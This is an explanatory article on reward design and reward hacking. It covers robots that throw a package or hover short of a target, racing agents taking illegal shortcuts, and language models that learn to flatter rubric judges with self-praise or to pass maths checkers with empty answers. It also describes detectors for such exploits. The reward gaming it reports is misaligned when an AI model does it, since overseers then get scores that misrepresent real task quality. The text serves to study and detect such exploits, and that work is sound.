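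REvolve's search also differs from Eureka's, which keeps only the best candidate. REvolve maintains 13 groups of rewards. GPT-4 creates a new reward by changing one component of an existing reward or combining components from two, and the new reward joins a group if its rating is at least the group's average. A reward can therefore contribute to a later one even if it is not the best.

The researchers tested each method with human feedback and with a handwritten formula for F. Viewers who had not taken part in the search then compared the best policies. Every policy started with a rating of 1,500.

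| Method | Driving | Humanoid running | Hand opening a door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver | 1586 | – | – |
| REvolve, human feedback | 1575 | 1586 | 1594 |
| REvolve, formula | 1529 | 1514 | 1524 |
| Eureka, human feedback | 1499 | 1557 | 1522 |
| Eureka, formula | 1411 | 1434 | 1443 |
| Expert-written reward | 1397 | 1407 | 1415 |

Human feedback raised the ratings of both methods on all three tasks. On the usual Elo scale, the 76-point gap between the two driving policies trained with human feedback means viewers would prefer REvolve's about 61% of the time. The researchers ran each search with only two random seeds, so the smaller gaps may not be reliable.

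More surprisingly, the policies chosen by people also scored higher on the handwritten formulas than the policies chosen using the formulas themselves. By contrast, human comments had made the humanoid run more slowly in Ma and colleagues' study. REvolve suggests that the comments gave GPT-4 more information than a few numbers did, especially for the humanoid and the hand, where the automatic feedback was sparse. Comments can thus improve a search both by changing what counts as good and by explaining how to achieve it.

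The driving results also show how much a rating depends on what the viewers saw. In the original environment, viewers rated REvolve's driver almost as highly as the human. The researchers then trained new drivers on the same reward in heavier traffic. The human completed all 1,000 steps there, but REvolve's driver lasted only 135 steps on average. The researchers suspect that the policy's vision system sometimes missed oncoming cars, which would be a fault in the agent, not the reward. Despite this gap, the handwritten formula gave similar scores of 0.75 to the human and 0.68 to REvolve's driver.

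Viewers would probably object to a video of a robot dragging its hip, but they cannot see the force on its motors, so they might like a smooth gait that would overheat a real machine. Human ratings and a measured penalty for motor force therefore catch different problems.

Comparing videos also takes people a lot of time. Ma and colleagues suggested in 2023 that vision-language models could watch the videos and write the comments, and several newer systems, including the one for Gran Turismo, do something similar. Others use the similarity between a picture of the robot's pose and the written instruction as F, and have the language model rewrite its code to raise that similarity. Lee and colleagues' 2026 system reviews whole videos. This matters for tasks such as pushing a package, because a humanoid can throw the package and still get it to the right place.

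## The humanoid that threw the package instead of pushing it

In another task from HumanoidBench, where human raters had found high-scoring gaits unnatural, a simulated humanoid has to move a package to a target about two metres away. Lee and colleagues' instruction was to walk to the package, stand behind it, stay in contact with it and push it to the target. They then used Eureka to search for a reward function. The resulting policies got the package to the target in 95% of runs, but the videos showed the humanoid throwing the package.

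The benchmark counts a run as a success, and ends it, once the package is within 10 centimetres of the target horizontally, regardless of what the robot does. As the code stands, a package still in the air above the target would pass. The package is a cube 80 centimetres wide, but it weighs only about 2.6 kilograms, so throwing it doesn't take much force.

Lee and colleagues' Reward Design Agent adds a step in which a vision-language model watches the trained policies and reports what they do wrong.

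### Success and alignment

The study gives every policy two scores. The success rate is the proportion of runs that pass the benchmark's test. The alignment rate is based on ratings by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 of how well the behaviour follows the instruction. GPT-4.1 receives the instruction and 50 frames from a video, and returns a number from 1 (completely incorrect) to 5 (fully correct). Lee and colleagues report 60 ratings per task, which come from training three policies, recording five videos of each and rating each video four times. They rescale the average to between 0 and 1.

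The experiments covered 12 short tabletop tasks for a robot arm, from the ManiSkill benchmark, and four longer humanoid tasks. GPT-5, a newer OpenAI model, wrote the rewards for both Eureka and the Reward Design Agent, and both methods had the same amount of training. They differed mainly in the feedback GPT-5 received, which was purely numerical in Eureka.

The two systems scored similarly on the tabletop tasks. The Reward Design Agent reached 0.90 for success and 0.95 for alignment, and Eureka reached 0.87 for both. One exception was a task where the arm has to stand a peg upright, in which Eureka's policies always succeeded but scored only 0.46 for alignment.

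The humanoid tasks separated the systems more clearly. Each cell gives success first and alignment second.

| Task | Eureka | Reward Design Agent | Handwritten reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing an object | 0.80 / 0.79 | 0.67 / 0.96 | 0.20 / 0.42 |
| Delivering the package | 0.95 / 0.29 | 1.00 / 0.67 | 0.00 / 0.04 |
| Opening a door and going through | 0.00 / 0.29 | 0.00 / 0.17 | 0.00 / 0.17 |
| Basketball | 0.33 / 0.50 | 0.00 / 1.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
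| Average | 0.52 / 0.47 | 0.42 / 0.70 | 0.05 / 0.16 |

The package task is the best evidence that a high success rate can hide a fault, because both systems nearly always succeeded at it and only their alignment rates differed. The researchers' project page, *RDA*, lists package delivery among the tasks that only their system solved, which is true only if the way the package gets there counts as part of solving the task.

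The benchmark designers' handwritten rewards did worse than both systems on both success and alignment. Their averages are 0.05 for success and 0.16 for alignment in the paper's chart, but 0.08 and 0.25 in its text. The individual task scores match the chart. A humanoid that never delivers the package can't follow the instruction either, so low alignment here can reflect an inability to do the task as well as how the agent behaves.

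### From a video to a line of code

The Reward Design Agent first has GPT-5 split the instruction into subtasks. The package task had seven, including walking to a position behind the box, placing both hands on its rear face and pushing it forward. GPT-5 then writes eight rewards, and the system trains a policy on each and records three rollouts per policy. For every rollout, GPT-5 receives 20 images and the values of the reward's components, then scores each subtask 0, 0.5 or 1 and explains the score. The average of these scores is the fitness measure F. GPT-5 uses the explanations to revise first the subtasks and then the rewards, and the cycle runs five times. A search for one humanoid task takes 240 to 360 hours of GPU time.

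The early package policies got the box to the target by leaning on it. Their success rate reached 1.0 by the second round, but alignment started at only 0.30. In Lee and colleagues' example rollout, the humanoid crouches behind the box and pushes with its upper body. GPT-5 scored the subtask about hands 0.5. GPT-5's explanation was that the rewards for moving the box had outweighed the reward for using the hands, based on a hand-contact reward of only 0.14 at step 35 and 0.25 at step 40, on a scale up to 1.

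GPT-5 then rewrote the subtask to require both palms flat on the rear face and continuous contact. It also increased the weight on hand contact and made the rewards for moving the box depend on it. With shorter names, the new lines are:

```
both_hands = min(left_contact, right_contact)
forward    = forward * both_hands
progress   = progress * both_hands
```

Each contact value lies between 0 and 1. If the left hand scores 0.8 and the right hand 0, their average is 0.4 but their minimum is 0, so the agent earns nothing from these two terms by pushing with one hand or with its chest. The minimum works like the product in DrEureka's reward for the walking robot, where speed could not make up for bad posture. Alignment on the task rose to about 0.68 by the end of the search.

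It is less clear that leaning broke the instruction. The short version requires contact with the package but does not mention hands. A longer version, in the paper's appendix, requires both hands behind the box. Leaning satisfies a literal reading of the short version, whereas throwing breaks both versions. If GPT-5 used the short version, it added the requirement about hands itself. Most people would probably agree with that reading, but the fitness measure then depends on how GPT-5 interprets the person's intent.

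The review may also have missed something. In the same rollout, the box stopped just outside the target and the humanoid stayed pressed against it until the run ended, so the run did not count as a success. GPT-5 put this down to imprecise placement. However, in the first reward that Lee and colleagues print for this task, delivering the package earns 8 once and ends the run, while the other terms together pay up to 1.1 at every step. With the study's discount factor of 0.98, a steady 0.5 per step is worth

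0.5 / (1 − 0.98) = 25

over a long run. An agent would do better to stop just short of the target and keep collecting, like the invented robot that hovered beside the table with the cup. This explanation is only a guess. The component names in GPT-5's review do not match the printed code, so the rollout may have come from a different reward, and later policies did finish the delivery.

GPT-5 did recognise hovering on the hardest tabletop task, where the arm has to plug a charger into a socket. The arm picked up the charger, lined it up and held it in front of the socket until time ran out. According to the review, the rewards for position and angle had levelled off there, so pushing further added little reward. One of the revised rewards added a term proportional to exp(−d/0.01), where d is the charger's distance in metres from its final position. This term is about 0.05 at three centimetres,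 0.37 at one centimetre and 1 when the charger is fully in, so most of the increase comes in the last centimetre.

### How much the video review contributed

Lee and colleagues started from Eureka and added one feature at a time to find out which part of the system mattered. They reported averages over two tasks, the package and the charger.

| Version | Success | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 0.50 | 0.31 |
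| Continuing from the best earlier policy | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Adding video review | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Adding subtasks | 1.00 | 0.84 |

Video review accounts for nearly all of the gain in alignment, from 0.35 to 0.82. But the average combines two different problems, since Eureka's policies delivered the package in the wrong way and never plugged in the charger at all. Between Eureka and the full system, alignment rose from 0.33 to 1.00 on the charger and from 0.29 to 0.67 on the package. More than half of the overall improvement therefore came from the charger task, where the success rate would have shown the failure without any video.

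The benefit of subtasks is doubtful. In the scores for individual tasks, the full system's success rate is 0.67 on the charger and 1.00 on the package. The average is 0.83, the same as without subtasks.

Increasing the number of candidate rewards per round from one to eight raised the full system's success on these two tasks from 0.20 to 1.00 and its alignment from 0.46 to 0.84. A search that judges policies by video could in principle favour ones that only look right, as happened when the simulated hand moved between the camera and the object. GPT-4.1's ratings showed no sign of this, but they would not reveal it if GPT-4.1 made the same mistakes as GPT-5.

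### One model checking another

Lee and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-5 for the final ratings to reduce the risk of bias between the model that writes the rewards and the one that evaluates the results. GPT-5 therefore doesn't rate the results of its own reward functions, but both models come from OpenAI. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' mistakes overlap more when the models share a developer and when they are individually more accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

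Even a moderate overlap matters. Suppose that two judges each miss 20% of faults. If their mistakes are independent, both miss the same fault 4% of the time. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.25, the figure becomes

0.2² + 0.25 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.08

so twice as many faults get past both. The 20% is invented, but 0.25 is the correlation that *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) measured when pairs of models judged the same written claims. Nobody has measured it for GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 watching robots.

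People could have settled the matter by rating some of the same videos, but Lee and colleagues report no such check. One was needed, because GPT-4.1 gave the Reward Design Agent's basketball policies a perfect 1.00 although they never scored a basket. The rating instructions reserve 4 and 5 for videos in which the agent achieves the goal, so their videos should have received 3 at most. Lee and colleagues observed that the rewards for catching the ball discouraged the agent from learning to throw it. Without the basketball task, the average alignment would be 0.60 for the Reward Design Agent and 0.46 for Eureka, which reduces the lead from 0.23 to 0.14.

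It is also unclear how Lee and colleagues calculated the scores from the ratings. They say they divided the average rating by 5, which could never give less than 0.2, but many of the published scores are lower and some are 0. Allowing for rounding, all 64 scores for individual tasks are multiples of 1/24. Averages of 60 ratings would usually fall between those multiples, so the scores probably come from fewer ratings or a coarser scale.

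Other studies have compared such judges with people. In *OSCAR* (2026), GPT-5 judged whether real robots had succeeded in 100 clips, half of them successes, and agreed with the human label on 78. Success is usually easier to see than whether the robot used the right method. *RoboJudge* (2026) reports that existing judges often miss faults in how objects interact, or infer from an incorrect final state that a task is complete. *RoboWorM* (2026) also found that vision-language models struggle with fine physical detail. Both studied AI-generated videos, whose faults may differ from those of a simulated robot. According to *FailBench* (2026), which collects 2,197 recorded robot attempts for testing judges, earlier work sometimes checked a whole evaluation system against people without testing the judge separately.

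### What the judge saw in Gran Turismo

In the Gran Turismo study, Ma and colleagues, a different team from Eureka's, tested GPT-4.1's judgment against people's. They used GPT-4.1 to compare racing agents trained on different generated rewards. Ten people who knew the game then watched pairs of the same agents and chose the better one in each pair.

| Who judged | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
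| Another person | 79% |
| GPT-4.1 with video and driving data | 74% |
| GPT-4.1 with driving data only | 71% |
| GPT-4.1 with video only | 63% |

Random choices would agree half the time. The 74% is close to how often people agree with each other, but most of it comes from numerical data such as position and speed. In Lee and colleagues' study, GPT-5 received numbers along with the images when it reviewed rollouts, but GPT-4.1 had only the video and the instruction when it gave the final ratings, which is the condition in which it did worst here. The comparison isn't exact, because two half-trained racing agents may be harder to tell apart than a push and a throw.

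The racing team asked for an agent that wins while obeying motorsport rules and showing good sportsmanship. Some agents gained places by taking illegal shortcuts, which a score based only on finishing position would have rewarded. The team therefore also measured how long each agent spent off the track and how long it spent in contact with other cars. It compared these times with those of GT Sophy, a superhuman racing agent trained on a reward that experts had refined over time. The team counted an agent as finishing last if either time exceeded that of the worst of five GT Sophy agents.

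In the main version of the system, one of the researchers watched the best agent after each round and wrote comments for the language model. All ten searches produced an agent within the limits, and three of these finished higher on average than GT Sophy. When a language model wrote the comments instead, only three of the ten agents stayed within the limits. GPT-4.1 chose the best agent in both versions, so its choices alone did not keep the agents within the limits.

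This comparison probably exaggerates the value of a human observer. The prompt for the replacement comments instructed the model to describe the driving without calling anything good or bad, whereas the researcher was free to criticise. A model allowed to criticise might have done better.

Ma and colleagues examined 200 generated rewards from the main version, and all of them penalised both collisions and leaving the track. But a penalty discourages a shortcut only if it outweighs what the shortcut gains, so the weights matter as much as the list of terms. In one test, the team adjusted the weights of a poor reward until it correlated almost perfectly with a good one. The retrained agent finished higher but collided more.

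The system also produced agents that race in reverse and others that drift around corners. These behaviours were new to reinforcement learning in the game, but the team had requested them, so they were intended.

### Comparing a reward with a person's ranking

Video review has to wait until an agent has trained on each reward. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, proposed a way to check the reward itself. A person ranks a set of recorded rollouts, and a program ranks the same rollouts by the return each would earn under the reward. The trajectory alignment coefficient measures how well the two rankings agree:

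σ = (P − Q) / √( (P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀) )

P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The result ranges from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

Their example is a car that can drive safely for a return of 10, stay parked for 0, or crash for −50. A fourth option is a gamble with a 90% chance of driving safely and a 10% chance of crashing. Its expected return is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so it ranks above staying parked. A person would presumably rather stay parked. The two rankings agree on the other five of the six pairs, so their rank correlation is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. For parking to rank above the gamble, a crash would have to return less than −90.

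The example also shows that a single number leaves out how serious a disagreement is. Every pair counts equally, but the one disagreement here is about whether to accept a one-in-ten chance of a crash. Under this reward, an agent that can drive safely will do so, but one that can't will take that chance rather than stay parked.

The coefficient also depends on which rollouts the person ranks. If none of them shows a thrown package, a reward that favours throwing can still score 1. Muslimani and colleagues recommend collecting varied behaviour, for instance from agents partly trained on different rewards. In the hungry-thirsty gridworld, they found that 12 such rollouts gave nearly the same result as 1,200. A humanoid can move in far more ways than that agent, so it would probably need more than 12.

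They tested the measure with 11 reinforcement learning practitioners, who had to pick the better of two rewards for the gridworld. The participants chose correctly 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards and 93% when they also saw the coefficients. The ranking came from the task's true score, not from a person, so the study shows that the coefficient helps when the ranking is reliable.

Ma and colleagues used a version of the coefficient, based on GPT-4.1's earlier choices instead of a person's ranking, to discard poor rewards before training. Their later analysis showed that it needed about 100 comparisons to predict which agent GPT-4.1 would prefer. Each search had collected at most 40, so the filter probably contributed little to their results.

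Instead of only checking a reward, one can train a reward to score well on the coefficient, as Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, did. The original formula counts pairs, so a small change to the reward usually leaves it unchanged and gives training nothing to follow. They replaced it with a smooth version and minimised

L = 1 − E[ y · tanh( α(G₁ − G₂) ) ]

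where G₁ and G₂ are the returns of two rollouts, y is 1 if the first is preferable and −1 if the second is, and α sets how sharply the function responds to differences. A pair that the reward ranks badly wrong has almost no influence, because tanh is nearly flat there. Under the usual Bradley–Terry loss, such a pair keeps pulling on the reward, even if the label was a mistake.

Muslimani and colleagues used this method in Gran Turismo to learn a reward for aggressive driving from 118 comparisons, in which collisions, time off the track and attempts to overtake counted as signs of aggression. The learned reward raised the game's default weight on overtaking from 0.5 to 2.7 and reduced the penalty for collisions almost to zero. Agents trained on it hit other cars and left the track more often, but they did not attempt significantly more overtaking or finish significantly higher. The researchers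 explain that contact can send a car into a spin and that leaving the track slows it down. The agents were aggressive by the definition used to label the comparisons, but someone who wanted aggression in order to gain places would mostly have got more collisions.

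## Learned judges as rewards for language models

No instrument measures the quality of a summary the way a racing simulator records collisions, so developers who train language models by reinforcement learning often take the reward from a learned judge. The judge may be a reward model fitted to people's comparisons, or another language model with a list of things to check. Here the policy is the language model being trained, and the judge usually gives one number for a whole answer.

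### From comparisons to a reward

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to play games and control simulated robots using people's choices between clips of one or two seconds. They likened the learned rewards to Elo ratings, since the gap between two clips' rewards predicts which clip a person will choose. They assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because people sometimes make mistakes even when the difference is obvious.

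*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts. Its reward model gives a number r(x, y) for a summary y of a post x, and learns it by the Bradley–Terry rule, as Motif's reward model did for NetHack messages. Training depends only on the differences in reward between summaries that someone compared, so it doesn't directly constrain the reward for a summary unlike any of them.

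People preferred the summaries of a policy with 1.3 billion parameters trained with this method to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times its size that had only learned to imitate human summaries. The trained policies also wrote longer summaries, and for a larger policy, length explained about a third of the advantage over imitation. This isn't necessarily a fault, since a longer summary can cover more of the post, but a reward model can easily overvalue length.

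### Why training finds the errors

Suppose that the reward for an answer is its true quality plus a random error. An answer with an unusually high reward is then probably good, but its error is probably also in its favour. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work this out for independent, normally distributed quality X and error Z. On average, the share of an answer's extra reward that reflects real quality is

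Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If the two variances are equal, an answer whose reward is 4 above average is only 2 above average in quality. Selecting answers this way improves quality by half as much as the reward suggests, but it never makes the answers worse.

Answers get worse when the reward model's errors grow as the policy moves away from the answers the reward model was trained on. If longer answers were better in all the training comparisons, the reward model may keep rewarding extra length far beyond the longest answer in those comparisons. Training pushes the policy towards such answers because they get the highest rewards. Gao and colleagues saw policies write very long answers where people would have preferred a short one.

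Stiennon and colleagues tried to keep the policy close to familiar text by subtracting a penalty:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ]

Here π₀ is the policy before reinforcement learning and π is the current one. If the current policy is 100 times as likely to write a certain summary as the original was, the reward for that summary falls by 4.6β. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) also describes a policy deliberately trained much too hard against the reward model. The post *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022) reproduces some of the resulting summaries. Almost all of them follow one template, with the same misspellings and an invented word, whatever the Reddit post was about.

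### The hand in front of the camera

The simulated hand that seemed to grasp an object by moving between it and the camera came from the same project as Christiano and colleagues' paper. The project also succeeded in teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour to make, according to OpenAI's announcement, *Learning from human preferences* (2017). The researchers spent two hours writing a reward function for the same task, and it produced a less elegant backflip.

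The hand differs from the long answers because the reward model had correctly learned people's choices, but those choices were wrong. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting new comparisons throughout training keeps the policy from exploiting the reward model's weaknesses, since people can mark down a new trick as soon as it appears in the clips, but this fails when people can't see the trick. More comparisons from the same camera would only have reinforced the error, so the researchers added visual cues to help people judge depth.

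### The wedding parties

*Mysteries of mode collapse* retells a story from Paul Christiano, who led the research on comparisons at OpenAI. Researchers there had accidentally over-trained a text model against a reward model for positive sentiment. Every story the model continued ended up describing a wedding party. The plot usually got there reasonably, but at least once the model ended the story with a section break and started an unrelated one about a wedding.

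The reward model probably scored weddings higher than other happy events, however the story began. It also scored each story separately, so the reward could not account for repetition across stories, though someone reading many of them would object to it. Human comparisons of single answers have the same limitation.

The post suggests that the section break might be a form of power-seeking, because it frees the model from the constraints of the earlier text. A simpler explanation is that some stories can't reach a wedding quickly without a section break. Nobody at OpenAI looked into it, as far as Christiano knew. The account is second-hand, and the researchers had tried only prompts from a collection of fiction, so other kinds of text might have produced different behaviour.

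### Quality against distance

Measuring how quality rises and then falls requires many judgements of true quality, which are expensive to collect from people. Gao and colleagues used a model instead. This "gold model", a reward model with 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from these labels. The researchers then optimised answers against a small model and checked them with the gold model.

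They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. In both cases they measured how far the answers had moved from the original policy by

d = √KL, where KL = E[ log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) ]

The average is over answers from the optimised policy. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is 0 if optimisation has not changed the policy. For best-of-n sampling, it equals log n − (n − 1)/n. Since d is the square root of the KL divergence, picking the best of 4 answers gives a d of 0.8, the best of 1,000 gives 2.4, and the best of 60,000 gives 3.2.

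The gold scores followed two simple curves:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The original policy scores 0. Gao and colleagues connect α with the harmless kind of error, which only wastes part of the gain, and β mainly with the errors that appear far from the training data. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.1, best-of-n sampling gives:

| d | α − βd | True quality |
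|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | −0.2 | −2.4 |

Quality peaks at d = α/(2β) = 5 and is back to zero at d = 10. Beyond that, the chosen answers are worse than the ones the policy wrote before any optimisation. With these values, nobody would reach even the peak by sampling, because a d of 5 means picking the best of about 200 billion answers. Smaller reward models had a larger β, and gold scores did rise and then fall in the experiments.

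For reinforcement learning, quality peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). With α = 1 and β = 0.4, which are also invented values, the peak is at about 4.5 and quality returns to zero at about 12.2. The small reward model's score keeps rising roughly in proportion to d, so a chart of the training reward does not show that the answers are getting worse.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then found that it also held at n = 60,000, which is better evidence than a good fit to the original data. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger policy started with better answers and gained less, but its quality peaked at almost the same distance. A KL penalty like the one Stiennon and colleagues used had the same effect on true quality as stopping training earlier, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may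 depend on the training settings.

They also estimated the benefit of fresh comparisons. If a new reward model replaces the old one after each of k equal stages, the quality predicted by the reinforcement learning formula rises by βd log k. In the example, four stages would raise quality at d = 12.2 from zero to 6.8. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same across stages and that the distances can simply be added, neither of which they tested.

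The gold model's labels are correct by definition, so the experiment's curves don't cover cases like the robot hand, where the labels are wrong. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work.

Later research found the same problem in methods that train on comparisons directly, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to human ones. The reinforcement learning curve fitted these results too, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Adding a correction for length, a well-known bias, did not stop the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

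*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), reports that many reward models still do poorly on questions that differ in subject or difficulty from their training data. It also warns that a reward model's accuracy on a test set may not predict how well it works as a reward. Training a language model against a reward model favours answers that score highly, and these can differ from the ordinary answers in the test set.

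### Judges with a checklist

According to the survey, language models that write a critique before giving a score usually pick better answers than reward models of the same size that output only a number. Developers can also give such a judge a rubric, a list of criteria for the particular question, which a person or another language model writes. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) gives the usual reward as

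R(x, y) = Σₖ wₖ sₖ(x, y) / Σₖ wₖ

where sₖ is 1 if the judge finds that answer y meets criterion k and 0 if not, and wₖ is the weight of the criterion. Suppose that an answer to a medical question should recommend seeing a doctor (weight 5), give the correct dose (3) and use plain language (2). An answer that does everything except give the dose earns 7/10.

This reward can fail because the judge marks a criterion as met when it isn't, or because the rubric leaves out something that matters. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates the two by having strong judges compare answers with and without the rubric. The judges preferred the trained model when they used the rubric, but the model from before training when they didn't. The gains were mostly on criteria that check whether something is present, such as completeness. A policy can meet these by adding material,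 and the rubric may have no criterion that penalises any resulting loss of accuracy or readability. A better judge would still mark the same criteria as met, so it can't correct for what the rubric leaves out.

*Rubric Dropout* looks for the training judge's errors by also grading answers with a stronger model from a different family. The video ratings of robots lacked this separation, since both models came from OpenAI. Every 20 training steps, the researchers record how far the training judge overrates the policy and how many criteria it marks as met that the stronger judge rejects. They acknowledge that the stronger judge can also be wrong.

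A learned judge can be misled by what an answer says about itself. In ACES, a system that Pourcel and colleagues presented in 2024, one language model writes programming puzzles and another labels them. Comments in the generated code misled the labelling model about the puzzles. Dharna and colleagues cite the work as a case of language models manipulating a labelling system. "Manipulating" may be too strong, because comments are a normal part of code and the labelling model read them with the rest of it.

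### Planting a bias in the judge

Real judges have many biases at once, and nobody knows the true quality of most answers, so it is hard to tell when a rising score stops reflecting improvement. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by adding a bias of their own. They computed the reward as

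reward = clean score + 0.5 × b

where the clean score comes from an ordinary judge with a rubric, and b is 1 if a second judge detects a chosen feature in the answer and 0 otherwise. The policy trains on the sum, while the researchers can follow the two parts separately.

They tried four features: particular words, phrases of blessing, praise of the answer within the answer, and a fixed format. They tested each on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks, and on HealthBench, a set of medical questions. The policy was Qwen3-4B, and both judges were the larger Qwen3.5-27B.

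In six of the eight runs, the policy learned to exploit the bonus. The total reward kept rising while the clean score levelled off or fell. Wang and colleagues dated the start of the exploitation to the first step at which the gap between the two scores was large and the feature was common among the highest-scoring answers. They repeated the calculation with 12 pairs of thresholds and took the most frequent result.

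| Tasks | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Exploitation starts at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

The odds ratio compares how often the feature occurred in good and poor answers during the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers. Within each set of tasks, exploitation always started earlier when the ratio was higher. Wang and colleagues suggest that training first reinforces a feature along with the good answers that contain it, until it is common enough to earn the bonus regularly. Self-praise was more common in poor answers, so learning to answer well discouraged it for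 hundreds of steps. This comparison covers only six runs, but the pattern also held in further runs with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.

Once an exploit had started, it spread faster if the policy could easily produce the rewarded feature. When asked to, Qwen3-4B produced the fixed format 66% of the time and each of the other features at least 95% of the time. The format was also the only exploit that spread slowly, and a larger bonus did not speed it up. Two runs showed no exploitation, one rewarding blessings in VerInstruct and the other rewarding the format in HealthBench. Wang and colleagues think these features were too rare there for the policy to discover them in time.

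The exploits hurt performance. On a separate test of following instructions, the original model scored 31.7. Training without a bonus raised the score to 33.3, but training with the bonus for self-praise lowered it to 23.7. On medical questions, the corresponding scores were 42.8, 47.4 and 36.1. The bonuses for words and blessings did less damage on medical questions, where the model still scored slightly higher than before training.

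However, the policy that had learned self-praise on VerInstruct scored 10.5 on a general test in which a language model compares answers, while the policy trained without a bonus scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the exploit happened to match the judging model's preferences. If so, a developer who relied on that test would have chosen the worse policy.

### Predicting which loophole a policy will find

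A planted bonus shows how exploitation develops, but developers also need to know which flaws in a real judge to worry about. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) studies judges that compare a policy's answer to a maths problem with the correct one. Some of these judges accept answers with no mathematical content, such as a single punctuation mark, an unsupported claim to be correct, or an opening phrase with nothing after it.

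A policy can learn such a trick only if it sometimes produces it and the judge then accepts it. Lyu and colleagues multiply the two rates:

exposure = (how often the policy produces the pattern) × (how often the judge wrongly accepts it)

Before training, they measure how often a pattern appears in the policy's answers and how often the judge passes it. With 256 answers per training step, a pattern that appears in 2% of answers and passes 60% of the time receives about 3.1 rewards per step. One that appears in 0.5% of answers and passes 90% of the time receives about 1.2. The second pattern would look more dangerous in an audit of the judge alone, although the policy will collect rewards for the first more than twice as fast.

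The policy, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, originally used the 14 known patterns in only 19 of 174,760 answers. Lyu and colleagues therefore briefly trained it on its own correct answers, with some replaced by the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and they rotated these shares between runs so that a pattern's frequency did not depend on how readily the judges accepted it.

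The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs, which used seven judges. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern was also the one the judge accepted most often in only six of these runs, and the one the policy produced most often in only two. Six further runs each had just two planted patterns, chosen so that the one with higher exposure was either accepted less often or produced less often than the other. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in all six, as well as the range of steps in which it would begin.

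A judge's overall accuracy was a poor predictor of whether the policy would exploit it. One judge was 97.9% accurate, but the policy exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. The model this judge was developed from was less accurate, at 93.3%, but the policy exploited it in only one run. The more accurate judge accepted a lone punctuation mark as an answer on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the other. Ordinary answers rarely take that form, so the flaw barely affects measured accuracy.

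Exploitation also occurred only on hard problems, which follows from the training method. Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, has the policy write several answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In groups of eight, where the judge accepts a fraction q of the answers, an accepted answer receives a weight of

√( 7(1 − q) / (8q) )

If the judge accepts only one of the eight answers, that answer gets a weight of 2.5, but if it accepts six, each gets 0.5. When a problem is too hard for the policy, an answer that uses a trick may be the only one that passes, and so have a large effect on training.

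Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with a rule that blocked one pattern. In the two runs where the rule blocked the pattern the policy had originally exploited, the policy exploited another one only 10 and 20 steps later than in the original runs. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in three of the four repeated runs, but it predicts only the first exploit. In several runs, a pattern that the judge accepted more often later replaced the first one.

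These predictions cover only patterns already listed, and a larger policy might find others. The three runs without planted patterns showed no exploitation in 300 steps. A developer can therefore use the method to decide which known flaw to repair first, but not to certify a judge as safe.

### Catching exploits in text and code

During training, a developer usually has only the answers and their scores. Wang and colleagues built a detector that works from these, a language-model agent that compares answers from early and late in training, guesses what has changed, and narrows down the step at which the change began. The agent could not see the clean scores or the planted bonus. Its best version estimated when all six exploits began with a total error of 120 steps, 82 of them from the slow-spreading format. Monitors that examined each step separately missed three exploits. A blessing at the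 end of an answer, for example, is suspicious only when nearly every answer has one. All six runs contained an exploit, so this test did not measure how often the detector would raise a false alarm.

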